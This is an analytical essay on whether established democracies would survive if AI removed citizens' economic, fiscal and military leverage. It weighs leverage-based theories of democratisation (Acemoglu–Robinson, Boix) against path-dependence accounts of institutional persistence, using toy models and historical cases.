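# Will democracies outlast the economic and military need for their citizens? Institutional persistence and material determinism in forecasts for AI

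## The question, and what would count as survival

Theories of democracy differ on what keeps a democracy going once it exists. Some point to material need: rulers and elites share power with ordinary people because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Others point to institutions such as elections, courts and parties, which tend to reproduce themselves and can outlive the circumstances that produced them. For much of the twentieth century these explanations were hard to tell apart, because the established democracies had both the institutions and the need. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the difference matter because it may remove the need while the institutions are still in place.

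Many of today's democracies took shape between the early nineteenth century and the middle of the twentieth, in states that relied on mass labour, broad taxation and mass armies. Much of that has since weakened. *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (Boix, 2021) reports that union membership in the United States has fallen from a third of workers just after the Second World War to around 10 percent, and many democracies have ended the draft. Yet these democracies still hold elections, and governments that lose them mostly leave office. But countries with weak unions still need most of their workers, and volunteer armies still consist of people, so it is unclear whether we can learn anything from this record about democracy in an economy that hardly needs human work.

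*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might gradually lose influence as AI spreads, argues that earlier machines mostly made workers more productive, whereas AI could replace them in a wide range of the state's functions. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Carvalho argues that AI's impact could be unlike that of earlier automation because it automates cognitive tasks, has global reach and matters to national security.

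### Democracy, breakdown and erosion

A democracy is a political system in which incumbents can lose elections and leave office when they do, nearly all adults may vote, and people are free to speak and organise against the government. The possibility of defeat is central to this definition. The political scientist Adam Przeworski wrote that "democracy is a system in which parties lose elections," a line that Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* ranks among the most important ideas in political science. A country where one party wins fair elections for thirty years is still a democracy, unless that party would have annulled the first election it lost.

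The definition includes the civil freedoms because elections do little without them. Haggard and Kaufman point out in *Backsliding* that opposition parties could not even form without rights of speech, assembly and association. They also include checks on the executive by courts and legislatures in their definition of democracy. *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's yearly survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), requires such checks only for liberal democracy. A country is an electoral democracy if it has free and fair elections, universal suffrage and a reasonably level playing field, and a liberal one if it also has working checks and a strong rule of law.

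Democratic breakdown is a change from democracy to dictatorship. Boix gives Germany in 1933 and Chile in 1973 as examples. In Chile the armed forces seized power, while in Germany a government that had taken office legally destroyed democracy.

Democratic erosion, or backsliding, is the gradual weakening of courts, press, legislature and elections by an elected government. It may end in breakdown or stop well short. Poland's democracy eroded but did not break down, because incumbents could still lose elections. Nord and colleagues date the decline from 2015, when the Law and Justice party came to power. The party lost the 2023 election, and a coalition under Donald Tusk took over. Nord and colleagues now record improvements in the independence of the high courts and in media freedom, both of which had suffered, but Poland's democracy score in 2025 was still below its 2015 level.

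Not all authors use the words this way. Bermeo, in *On Democratic Backsliding*, counts coups as a form of backsliding, though she finds that open-ended coups are in decline while elected leaders increasingly concentrate power. *Defining Key Concepts*, a typology from IFES, an organisation that works on elections, separates erosion from breakdown largely by speed and brazenness, and so classifies Poland after 2016 as a breakdown. That distinction is defensible for people who must respond to emergencies, but it is the wrong test of survival, because it would count Polish democracy as dead even though voters later removed the government.

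Hungary is a harder case. Nord and colleagues classed it as an electoral autocracy in 2025, a regime that holds elections without meeting the democratic standard. Over 16 years, Viktor Orbán had brought the courts and large parts of the media under his control, but in April 2026 he lost to the opposition and conceded the same evening. *Hungary* (2026), a report by the German broadcaster DW, notes that many Hungarian observers had long thought he could not be peacefully voted out, and that the country's distorted electoral laws worked against him this time.

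Whether Hungarian democracy had broken down depends on the test. If democracy requires only that incumbents can lose, it apparently had not, though nobody could be sure until the incumbent lost. By the stricter test, which also requires a level playing field, it had broken down, and the voters then began to bring it back. Any count of surviving democracies is uncertain for the same reason. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies in the world, but give a range of 74 to 95 to allow for borderline cases.

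### What people can withhold

Material leverage is a group's ability to harm rulers by withholding work, taxes or military service, or by revolting. These actions harm rulers in different ways, and some take effect faster than others.

Citizens' economic leverage comes from their work. When enough of them strike, production stops, owners lose income, and a government that depends on those owners soon hears their complaints. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, traces the power of strikes to industrialisation, which brought large numbers of workers together in economically important organisations in cities, where they could coordinate. The post adds that the threat of a strike loses most of its force if a walkout would stop only a small part of national production.

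Citizens have fiscal leverage because the state needs their taxes. A ruler whose subjects stop paying, hide their income or leave the country will sooner or later struggle to pay officials and soldiers. Even without the threat of a tax revolt, a government that lives on the proceeds of skilled work has reason to keep people educated and leave them room to innovate. *Gradual Disempowerment* emphasizes this incentive. If AI systems produce a large part of output, and with it a large part of the revenue, the state has less reason to invest in its people.

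Military leverage comes from the need for people who will fight. States with mass armies had to ask ordinary men to risk their lives, and the LessWrong post argues that this led to demands for representation and for the burdens of war to be shared fairly. Rulers also need people to police the streets and put down unrest, and a government whose troops refuse to fire on a crowd may fall within days. Citizens' capacity to revolt is also a source of military leverage. Boix argues that the stronger a government is relative to its citizens, the more easily an incumbent can exclude the opposition from power, and that this relative strength depends mainly on the weapons each side has.

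Citizens can have one of these forms of leverage without the others. A state funded by oil may have little use for its citizens' taxes but still need them as soldiers. A country with a small professional army may need few soldiers but depend entirely on income tax. So the claim that citizens have lost their leverage is rarely true or false unless it specifies which citizens and which kind of leverage.

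### Three distinctions

Whether democracy emerges is a separate question from whether it survives, because the original reason for conceding the vote doesn't settle what upholds it later. Suppose that a country's elites conceded the vote in 1900 because they feared strikes. Their great-grandchildren wouldn't necessarily take it back as soon as strikes became less threatening, since by then parties and careers would depend on elections, and abolishing them would be risky. But the vote wouldn't necessarily be safe either. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) claims that an unusual set of conditions both gave rise to modern democracy and enabled it to persist, and that those conditions may not last. The claims about emergence and persistence each need their own evidence, and the one about persistence is what matters for countries that are already democracies.

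A democracy persists formally if its elections and offices survive, and substantively if its citizens keep actual influence over who rules and what is done. Haggard and Kaufman describe a system that would persist only formally, with free and fair elections, civil liberties and at least some checks on the executive, but with leaders who answer to oligarchs and not to voters. In *AI's Real Dangers For Democracy*, Jackson and Woolley (2025) similarly warn that AI may add to the concentration of wealth and power and preserve "only the facade of democracy."

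How much this matters depends partly on what one wants from democracy. Przeworski's *Who Decides What Is Democratic?* distinguishes minimalist conceptions, which treat democracy as a method for processing conflicts, from maximalist ones, which expect it to embody the values or interests that people want it to realise. A maximalist may well declare democracy dead while its elections are running normally. Przeworski's *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* supports the minimalist view with the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that citizens can get rid of governments without bloodshed only in a democracy. That ability is worth having even when policy disappoints nearly everybody.

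But even the minimal conception has some substance. Nord and colleagues require that elected officials actually hold power, so a parliament that only ratified decisions made elsewhere would fail even their electoral standard. Haggard and Kaufman suspect that rule by oligarchs would show up in the institutions anyway, as weaker checks and a weaker rule of law. A workable test of substantive persistence is whether a majority that cares strongly about some policy can still get it by changing the government, even when the country's wealthiest people object.

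The remaining distinction, between a partial loss of leverage and a near-total one, decides how much the past can teach. A toy calculation shows why. Let *s* be the share of national output that would stop if every worker walked out, *p* the proportion of workers who would actually join, and *c* the cost to the elite of granting the strikers' demand, also as a share of output. Ignore everything else, such as who bears the losses and how long the strike lasts. The elite does better to give in when

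*p* × *s* > *c*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *s* is 60 percent, *p* is one half and *c* is 5 percent. The strike costs 30 percent of output, and the elite concedes. If the unions weaken until only a tenth of workers would join, the strike still costs 6 percent, and the elite still concedes, narrowly. An observer would see leverage fall by four fifths with no change in the result, and might conclude that leverage had never mattered. But if automation then cuts *s* to 2 percent, even a strike that every worker joins costs less than the concession, so the elite does not concede.

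The decline of unions lowers *p*. What people fear from AI is a fall in *s*, and a long run of experience with the one may say very little about the other. (The share *s* isn't the same as labour's share of income, by the way. A few hundred air traffic controllers can stop far more output than their wages would suggest.)

Boix distinguishes two degrees of automation that fit this picture. Under what he calls quasi-automation, AI replaces all but very highly skilled labour, so a minority would keep its economic leverage while the majority would lose most of theirs. Under full automation, machines do practically all economically valuable work, and the divide is between those who own capital and everyone else.

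### Two positions, strong and moderate

The strong version of material determinism is the view that regime type follows the distribution of economic and military leverage, with at most a short delay. On this view, elections are a less damaging way to settle disputes that people would otherwise settle through strikes or civil war. Once ordinary people would plainly lose such a conflict, the side that would win has no reason to keep honouring election results. Constitutions and courts might delay the end of democracy by a few years.

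The moderate version treats leverage as one of the main supports of democracy and expects its loss to make democracy more fragile. It doesn't set a date or rule out other supports. This is the version people actually defend. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes the loss of "one of the major drivers" of civic participation and democracy, which leaves room for others. The LessWrong post calls strong parties, civil society and an independent judiciary enormously important, but argues that they don't operate independently of the underlying distribution of power.

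Institutional persistence is the survival of political rules after the conditions that produced them have weakened or disappeared. The strong version of the persistence view is that an established democracy will last whatever happens to its material base, because everyone with political ambitions has learned to pursue them through elections. Few people accept the view in this form.

On the moderate version, institutions can absorb considerable damage and repair some of it. In the interview *Professor Przeworski*, Gultasli reports Przeworski's view that people may tolerate small transgressions but that major violations of democratic rules eventually meet resistance. Boix describes a mechanism he calls re-equilibration, in which politicians who fear losing the next election respond to voters' hardship with policies such as retraining, redistribution or new regulation. If the response works,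 it removes the strain that threatened democracy. Boix says this requires that the shock not be too abrupt or too large and that politicians still answer to the public. They may stop doing so if the owners of AI use their growing income to drown out the majority.

Given those conditions, Boix's position is quite close to that of the moderate determinists. Both sides accept that leverage matters and that institutions can resist for a while. They disagree about how long the resistance lasts and whether voters can use that time to replace what they are losing. Boix discusses, among other policies, granting every person capital at birth, which would give people an income that doesn't depend on anyone needing their work. An institutionalist can see this as a democracy restoring the conditions it depends on, while a determinist will ask what stops a later government from taking the capital back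 once its owners have nothing left to withhold.

The strong versions can at least be refuted. Strong determinism would be wrong if a democracy lasted for generations while its citizens had almost no leverage. An old, settled democracy that collapsed soon after its citizens lost their leverage, with no other apparent cause, would refute strong persistence. The moderate versions are more plausible but much harder to refute. For example, a determinist who allows for a delay of eighty years and an institutionalist who expects the institutions to hold for eighty years don't disagree about anything that people alive today are likely to observe.

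## Theories in which regime type follows economic and military leverage

Scholars who tie democracy to leverage disagree about whose leverage matters. Barrington Moore thought it was mainly that of the commercial middle class. His 1966 book *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* compared how large agrarian countries became modern. Landlords who held their peasants down by force, as in Prussia, needed a repressive state. Parliamentary government could develop where merchants and manufacturers grew strong enough to stand up to the crown and landlords, as in England.

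Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens instead gave workers the leading role. In *Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992), they compared Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean and found that the working class supported full democracy most consistently and large landlords opposed it most stubbornly. The middle classes often wanted the vote for themselves but not for the classes below them. On this account, industrialization favoured democracy because it enlarged the working class and weakened the landlords. An economy that hardly needed workers would reverse the growth of the working class, though it wouldn't restore the landlords' power.

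In Britain, at least, the evidence suggests that the middle class did not push for universal suffrage. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson reviewed the reform debates of the 1860s and found that, apart from a few radicals, middle-class politicians had little wish to let workers vote. Lord Elcho, a leading opponent of reform, warned that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich."

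Other theories start from what the ruler needs. In a 1985 article on taxation and representative government, Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien considered a ruler who needs revenue. He can tax land without its owner's cooperation, because land can't be moved. Merchants can hide their goods or ship them elsewhere, so he has to offer them something in return, such as a say over policy. The more easily they can avoid the tax, the more he has to offer. This theory explains early parliaments of property owners better than votes for the poor. In an automated economy, the same logic would give influence to the owners of AI systems that could move abroad, and none to people whose income the state did not need to tax.

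Rulers also need soldiers. In *Forged Through Fire* (2017), John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth argued that ordinary people won political rights where states needed large numbers of them to fight and had to bargain for their service. Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni developed a formal model of a similar idea. In their model, conscripts fight hard only if they expect to gain from victory. An oligarchy's promise to share wealth after the war may not be believable, so the oligarchs may have to share power instead. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson give another reason why so many democracies followed wars. Citizens who make up the army have great power until they go home, as in Germany in 1918.

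In Boix's theory, people accept losing an election if they expect to do better under democracy than under a dictatorship, after subtracting what they would lose in imposing one. They would lose less where the government is strong relative to its citizens. High inequality makes the rich less willing to accept democracy, because a poor majority will vote for higher taxes. Economic growth makes them more willing if an extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer. They are also more willing if they can move their assets or hide them from the state, since a hostile government can then do them less harm.

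In Boix's theory, AI could have opposing effects on democracy. If machines made a small group of owners very rich, inequality would rise, but so would income, which the theory says makes the rich more tolerant of taxes. Capital mobility reassures owners, but it also limits what a majority can get from them. One therefore cannot use the theory to predict whether an automated economy would be democratic without knowing how easily its capital can leave and how much it would cost a government to keep citizens from voting.

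### Why an elite would give up power

Acemoglu and Robinson ask why rich elites gave poor citizens the vote if poor voters would tax the rich. They answer that excluded citizens could strike, riot and ultimately revolt, and that the elite's promises of better treatment had little credibility because the elite could break them once the unrest ended.

Their model has two groups, an elite and the citizens. The elite holds de jure power, which comes from law and office. The citizens' de facto power comes from their numbers and organisation, and they have it only occasionally, because strikers lose wages and crowds eventually go home. The basic version treats the elite as the rich, although Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) note that it was the white population in South Africa and at times the military in Argentina.

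Take a society of ten people with a total income of 1,000. The richest has 500, and the other nine have about 56 each. If the nine revolt, they win and divide everything among themselves, but the fighting destroys part of the income. If it destroys 40 percent, 600 is left, or 67 each, and revolt pays. If it destroys 60 percent, they end up with 44 each and would have done better to stay at home. More generally, let *θ* be the elite's share of all income and *μ* the share that a revolt destroys. The citizens have 1 − *θ* of the original total before the revolt and 1 − *μ* after it, so revolt pays when

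*θ* > *μ*

(This is the notation of the 2006 book. In the 2000 paper *μ* is the share that survives, so formulas from the two can't be mixed.)

Suppose the revolt would destroy 40 percent. The elite can try to buy the citizens off with a 30 percent tax on everyone, returned in equal payments. Each citizen pays about 17 and gets back 30, which leaves 69, slightly more than the 67 from a revolt. But the elite has little reason to keep paying once the threat has passed. If the citizens see only a one in four chance that the elite will keep paying, the offer is worth about 59 to them, and they revolt.

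The vote solves this problem for both sides. Once the citizens can set the tax themselves, they can count on the 69 and have no reason to revolt. The richest person keeps 380 of the original 500, which is a good deal worse than before but much better than the nothing that a revolution would leave. So the elite extends the vote. (The example fixes the tax at 30 percent and ignores the costs of taxation. In the book those costs rise faster and faster with the tax rate, which stops the majority from voting for 100 percent.)

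The 2000 paper follows the same conflict over many periods, where the value of the elite's promise depends on how often the threat of revolt returns. If workers are so well organised that they can threaten a revolt most of the time, the elite will have to keep paying them, so its promise becomes believable even without extending the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a democracy, while Britain and France extended the franchise although their labour movements were weaker. Germany is a slightly awkward example because men over 25 could vote from the 1870s, though the parliament they elected couldn't appoint ministers.

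So even in this model, more leverage for citizens does not always make democracy more likely. Citizens who can never revolt get nothing, those who can revolt occasionally may get the vote, and those who can revolt nearly all the time may get only transfers.

Later work has revised the exact boundary between these outcomes. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) issued a correction to *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, and lecture slides by Acemoglu (2026), *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, restate the result with a middle range that the original proposition lacks. In that range, the elite extends the vote only with some probability, and revolutions sometimes happen. Citizens who expect to get the vote soon may be willing to wait, which tempts the elite to delay extending it. The main argument about promises still holds.

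The elite can also use force, and will prefer repression to democracy if repression costs it less than the taxes voters would impose. In the example, democracy costs the richest person 120 out of 500, or 24 percent, so repression that destroyed 20 percent of income would be worth it and repression that destroyed 30 percent would not. Democracy costs the elite more as inequality rises. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore expect democracy to emerge at middling levels of inequality. Few people care to revolt where incomes are fairly equal, as in Singapore, and the elite uses force to resist democracy where incomes are extremely unequal, as in apartheid South Africa and much of Central America.

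### When a coup pays

After democratisation, the elite can accept democracy or attempt a coup. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, added coups to the model. In their 2006 book, the elite gains from a coup if it destroys a smaller share of the elite's income than democratic taxes take.

Let *δ* be the elite's share of the population and *τ* the tax rate. The elite pays *τθ* of all income and gets back *τδ*, because the state returns the money equally to everyone. Dividing the difference by the elite's own income gives its net loss, so a coup that destroys a share *φ* of income pays when

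*φ* < *τ*(*θ* − *δ*) / *θ*

If the richest tenth has half of all income and the tax rate is 30 percent, the right-hand side is 0.3 × 0.4 / 0.5, or 24 percent. If it has nine tenths of all income, the same tax costs it about 27 percent of its income. The loss is only slightly larger because the elite was already paying much of the tax and getting little of it back. Greater inequality raises the loss mainly through the tax rate, because in the book it leads the majority to vote for higher taxes. If the elite has nine tenths of income and the rate is 60 percent, it loses about 53 percent.

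| Income share of richest tenth | Tax rate | Elite's net loss | Coup that destroys 20% | Coup that destroys 40% | Revolt pays if it destroys less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 24% | pays | does not pay | 50% |
| 90% | 30% | 27% | pays | does not pay | 90% |
| 90% | 60% | 53% | pays | pays | 90% |

Citizens may be able to prevent a coup by offering to lower taxes, but their promises, like the elite's, may not hold. The following examples use the first row and again assume a one in four chance that a promise holds. If a coup would destroy 20 percent of income, the citizens can prevent it by offering to cut the tax from 30 to 10 percent. The elite would lose 8 percent if the offer holds and 24 percent if it doesn't, so its expected loss is 20 percent, the same as from a coup. If a coup would destroy only 15 percent, even an offer to abolish the tax would not prevent it, because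 the elite would still expect to lose 18 percent.

Acemoglu and Robinson call a democracy "semi-consolidated" if it survives by making such concessions. They cite a study of El Salvador in the 1990s in which parties representing the majority offered less redistribution because they feared a coup. So if coups become easier to carry out, the threat alone can considerably weaken substantive democracy.

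### What a falling labour share would change

A fall in the labour share raises *θ* if the richest people own most of the capital. Suppose average income is 100 and the richest tenth's share of all income rises from half to nine tenths, with nothing else changed. Before the rise, a revolt that destroyed 60 percent of income would have left each citizen outside that tenth with 44 instead of 56. After the rise, each of them has 11, and the same revolt would make them four times richer. Their loss of income therefore makes them a greater threat to the rich, if they are still able to revolt.

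The elite's motive to end democracy also grows, modestly if the tax rate stays the same and a great deal if voters respond by raising taxes. But after a coup, the elite would have to govern people with very little to lose. The elite would have little reason to stage a coup if the resulting dictatorship had to make large transfers or restore the vote a few years later.

So a falling labour share leads to autocracy in this model only with a further assumption. Citizens might lose the ability to revolt, however much they would gain from it, which in the model means that *μ* rises to 1 or that occasions for revolt stop arising. Alternatively, coups might cost the elite so little that it would stage one to avoid even a modest tax bill. The two would reinforce each other, since the elite would gain more from a coup if it had no revolt to fear afterwards.

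AI could plausibly make both repression and coups easier. When the Romanian government used the army against demonstrators in December 1989, the army joined them and only the secret police stayed loyal. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce the risk of such defections, and Boix expects AI to strengthen the state's ability to monitor and repress. Much of the cost of a coup comes from people who stop working in protest. In Venezuela, opponents of President Hugo Chávez who had little formal power crippled the economy for two months with an oil strike that began in December 2002. A largely automated oil industry would have far fewer workers who could strike.

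Some changes would favour the citizens, though. Acemoglu and Robinson note that rebels can seize some assets more easily than others and that skills are among the hardest to take. Successful rebels might therefore have more to share out in an economy that ran on machines instead of skilled people. If the machines couldn't easily be moved abroad, voters could also tax them heavily, which would give citizens more reason to defend democracy. *Economic Origins* nonetheless treats easily taxed wealth, such as land, as a danger to democracy, because heavy taxes also give the owners more reason to attack it.

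The two theories also differ on growth. Boix expects higher incomes to soften the conflict. In the simple Acemoglu–Robinson model, people value each extra dollar equally, and the conditions for revolts and coups depend on shares of income, so doubling everyone's income leaves those conditions unchanged. AI could make an economy far richer and far more unequal at the same time. If Boix is right that people value each extra dollar less as they get richer, very rich owners might tolerate taxes on a scale that today's rich would resist.

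### Votes conceded without a threat

The British record is good evidence that fear of revolt mattered. When Earl Grey introduced the reform of 1832, he told Parliament that its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution." Riots had spread through the countryside in 1830, and riots in London's Hyde Park preceded the reform of 1867. Sweden stayed out of the First World War, but its Conservatives conceded reform in 1918, after revolutions in Russia and Germany and amid workers' protests at home.

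One rival explanation is party competition. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives helped defeat a Liberal reform bill in 1866 but carried a more radical one in 1867, perhaps hoping that the new voters would be grateful. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt this explanation. The Conservatives lost the election of 1868, though Acemoglu and Robinson concede that the defeat alone proves little, since politicians can misjudge voters. The distribution of new seats and voters is better evidence. The reform increased the electorate by 145 percent in the boroughs but only 45 percent in the counties, where Conservative support lay. This pattern suggests that Disraeli was trying to limit the damage from a change he thought inevitable.

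Other theories explain democratisation without revolt. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?*, ask why the British elite allowed democratisation when it held power. In Acemoglu's summary, clientelism (the exchange of favours for political support) is costly for the elite itself, and a wider franchise can reduce it because a few hundred thousand voters are harder to buy than a few hundred. Acemoglu also cites Galor and Moav, who suggest that the elite may have gained from a wider franchise because it wanted a better educated workforce.

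These rival explanations have different implications for an economy without workers. If elites shared power to get cleaner government, they might still find sharing it useful whatever happened to employment. If they shared power to get educated workers, automation would remove that reason, possibly without weakening anyone's ability to revolt.

Women's suffrage is the clearest case in which fear of revolution doesn't explain why the vote was extended. In Britain, Acemoglu and Robinson attribute it mostly to changed values. They argue that it posed little threat to the rich because it did not greatly change how much the poor could take from them. The suffragette leader Emmeline Pankhurst would have disputed the role of values. "Parliament never grants reform unless it is terrorised," she said, and her movement bombed railway stations. But the movement could not have overthrown the state, and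 women, about half the adult population, got the vote anyway. The United States also fits the theory poorly. White men there had gained the vote in every state by the late 1840s with relatively little conflict, and Acemoglu and Robinson call the American evidence "more mixed."

Cross-country comparisons partly support the theory. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), which explains the prize given to Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson, reviews the main tests. In a 2012 study, Haggard and Kaufman examined around 60 transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found conflict over distribution in more than half. A large minority had no such conflict, but no other theory they tested did better. Treisman reported that popular mobilisation preceded 75 to 84 percent of 270 episodes of democratisation between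 1800 and 2015.

Mobilisation is a broader concept than the threat of revolution. The Academy also cites several studies in which peaceful protest predicts democratisation, and a peaceful crowd may succeed because soldiers waver or the government is already divided. Aidt and Jensen came closer to testing the effect of fear. They recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and found that upheaval abroad made governments considerably more likely to extend the vote at home. But news of a revolution in a neighbouring country can spread democratic ideas as well as fear.

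This evidence supports a moderate claim about how democracies emerge. Popular unrest was a frequent cause of democratisation, and probably the most important one in several European countries, but it wasn't a necessary condition.

### How long democracy can outlast the threat

The theory explains less about whether democracy survives, and what it does imply fits rather poorly with strong determinism. The Acemoglu–Robinson model, the best-known formal model in which leverage creates democracy, depends on institutions that outlast the leverage. The vote satisfies citizens only because they will still have it after they lose the power to revolt. If the elite could cancel elections as soon as that power faded, the vote would be worth no more than the promise it replaced, and the citizens would revolt anyway.

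Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate this with an earlier case. In 1688 the English Parliament removed King James II with the help of a Dutch army. Parliament could not count on Dutch help in every later dispute with the crown, so while it was strong it changed the rules to secure regular sessions and control over public finance. These changes lasted after the foreign troops had left.

The 2000 paper assumes that the vote cannot be taken away once it is granted, remarking that exclusion is costly once parties have formed. The 2001 paper drops this assumption but treats coups as unimportant in the established rich democracies. That was reasonable for those countries in 2001, but it can't be assumed for an automated economy, because automation might change the cost of a coup.

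The Academy notes that all 27 countries that one widely used dataset classifies as democracies in 1920 were also democracies in 2020. Comparing only these two dates can overstate how durable democracy is, because it misses any country that lost democracy in between and later regained it, as Germany did.

Democracy may also take less from the rich in practice than the model assumes. In a 2013 study, Acemoglu and three co-authors found that democracies raise more in taxes than dictatorships but that the effect on inequality is much smaller, or absent. If elites do lose less, they have less reason to mount a coup, and democracy could survive even if coups became much easier. That would be less comforting if the losses are small because elites already get their way. Acemoglu and Robinson explored this possibility in a 2008 model in which elites respond to democracy by investing more in informal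 power.

Regime type can lag behind leverage in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, because regimes change only when a crisis leaves people with less to lose from a revolt or coup. They focus on recessions, when people have less income to lose from turmoil, and point to the coups in Brazil in 1964, Chile in 1973 and Argentina in 1976, which all came during economic difficulties. Argentina shows how quickly regimes can change when neither side can make its gains permanent. It gained effective male suffrage in 1912, but a coup ended democracy in 1930. Democracy returned in 1946, 1973 and 1983, with coups in 1955 and 1976.

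In a country whose citizens were losing their leverage, democracy would therefore last for a long time and then perhaps end suddenly. Elections could continue for decades after the owners of capital had become able to end them, if no crisis made the attempt worthwhile, and an observer would see nothing unusual until a crisis came. The model's periods could represent years or generations, however, so a forecaster can't use it to estimate how long this would take.

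## Path dependence and the ways institutions reproduce themselves

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, democracy can outlast the threat of revolt because ending it is costly. Historical institutionalists suggest further reasons it might last. They are political scientists and sociologists who explain present-day politics by tracing how institutions arose and what has sustained them. Their best-known idea is path dependence, a process in which early steps in one direction make further steps that way more likely and harder to reverse.

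Not everybody uses the term so strictly. *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence* notes that it can mean anything from the vague notion that history matters to a "lock-in" that makes change unlikely or impossible. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses the strict sense, which is the one that matters for democracy. If each election makes the next one harder to cancel, an old democracy has some protection even after the original reasons for democracy have gone. The looser claim that the past influences the present doesn't imply that an old democracy is any safer than a new one.

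### What an urn can and can't show

Pierson explains the process with an urn, following the economist Brian Arthur. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. Suppose the first three draws are red, which happens one time in four. The urn then holds four red balls and one black, so the next draw has an 80 percent chance of being red. Black now has a one-in-sixteen chance of becoming the majority in the long run.

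Three black draws at the start would have had the opposite effect, so red can win without being better than black. As Pierson says, this rule can produce any mix, and a final share of about 50 percent red is as likely as one of about 90 percent. One colour therefore need not come to dominate, although Ebbinghaus (2005) writes in *Can Path Dependence Explain Institutional Change?* that one will.

A large urn with 800 red balls and 200 black has the same share of red, 80 percent, as the small urn with four red and one black. After three black draws in a row, the small urn is evenly split, while the large one is still 79.8 percent red. On the persistence view, an old democracy is like the large urn, in that one failed coup, or one president who refuses to concede, hardly changes what people expect next time.

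But the urn is a closed system, as Ebbinghaus points out, and only something outside the model can end the lock-in. Suppose someone looks into the urn and deliberately picks a black ball every time, still adding another black one. The 800 red balls no longer affect which ball is picked, but they remain the majority for the next 599 picks, so an observer who only counted the balls would conclude that the lock-in was still strong.

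A disputed election is like a few contrary draws from the urn. Automation might be more like a change in the rule, if it altered the reasons powerful people go along with democracy. Judging whether it would requires knowing those reasons, which the urn model doesn't include.

### Critical junctures

In politics, the counterpart of the early draws is a critical juncture. Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen defined it in a 2007 article as a period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. The period has to be short compared with how long its effects last. It can end without change, as when a country nearly adopts a new constitution but keeps the old one.

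The sociologist James Mahoney defined path dependence more strictly in 2000. In a passage quoted in *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), he reserves the term for sequences that start with contingent events, which earlier conditions cannot explain, and then run in a largely deterministic way. The British and Swedish franchise reforms fit this definition rather badly. If fear of revolt drove them, earlier conditions explain them quite well. Pierson's version is more useful here because it only requires that the reforms reinforced themselves afterwards.

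Kathleen Thelen, another historical institutionalist, objected that urn-like models are too open at the start and too rigid later. Political choices are rarely unconstrained, even at the start. Firms that back a losing technology may go out of business, but political losers usually remain, and they can wait for better conditions or use the existing rules for their own purposes. Rich opponents of redistribution, for example, were still there after workers got the vote, and many of their successors still have the money to try again to stop it.

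*The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* argues that it is hard to know exactly what researchers mean when they call an event a critical juncture for some outcome, because the literature lacks a theory of causality. If someone says that the 2020s are a critical juncture for democracy, it is fair to ask which choice would have led to which different result.

### Four mechanisms that could keep a democracy going

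Mahoney distinguished four mechanisms by which institutions reproduce themselves, each with its own weak point.

| Mechanism | Why the institution lasts | What can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | People expect to lose more by switching than they would gain | Competition, or learning that an alternative pays better |
| Functional | It serves a purpose in a larger system | A shock that changes what the system needs |
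| Power | A group that benefits is strong enough to defend it | That group weakens or its opponents grow stronger |
| Legitimation | People believe it is right | Their beliefs change |

The utilitarian mechanism depends on how hard it is to switch institutions. Arthur listed four sources of increasing returns in technology, and the economic historian Douglass North applied them to institutions. Institutions are expensive to set up, and people get better at using the ones they have, develop routines that fit together, and tend to back whatever they expect others to back. For instance, politicians in a democracy have learned to win votes and would need quite different skills to rise under a dictator. A general whom the president asks to annul an election has to guess whether other generals, judges and bankers will go along, and a wrong guess could be ruinous.

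Much of this would survive if citizens lost their leverage, but not all of it. The general may expect the plot to fail because he expects a nationwide strike. Suppose again that an elite loses 24 percent of its income to democratic taxes, and that a coup would cost it 40 percent. In one country, 25 points of that loss would come from strikes and tax refusals, and 15 from confusion among the elite's own lenders, lawyers and officials. In another country, citizens would account for 15 points and confusion for 25. Both democracies are equally safe today. If automation removed the damage that citizens can do, a coup would cost the elite 15 percent in the first country, which is less than it loses to taxes, and 25 percent in the second, which is still more.

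These numbers are invented, and the real split would be hard to measure because a coup causes both kinds of disruption at once. AI could also make switching easier for the elite. Software might run a new administration that thousands of officials would otherwise need years to learn. Pierson notes that governments can sometimes coordinate a jump from one path to another, as Britain's did with the metric system, but he doubts that they can often do so when switching is hard.

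The functional explanation is that democracy persists because it meets needs of the wider system. Some of its functions depend on what citizens contribute. Elected parliaments make it easier to raise taxes and armies, and competition for votes encourages spending on the schools that employers rely on. Automation would make these functions less valuable, but societies would still need to settle who governs without a war among the contenders and to reassure investors that the government won't seize their property.

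But neither of those remaining functions requires universal suffrage. England's Parliament reassured the crown's creditors after 1688, when only a small minority of men could vote. So a heavily automated economy might benefit greatly from a parliament of property owners but little from a mass electorate. Elections also inform rulers about discontent, but rulers with good surveillance could learn about it without elections, and they need to know about it mainly when the discontented can harm them.

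Pierson warns against explaining institutions by the functions they serve, since an institution may have begun by accident or may outlast its original advantages. Even convincing evidence that democracy had lost several functions would not show that it was about to end.

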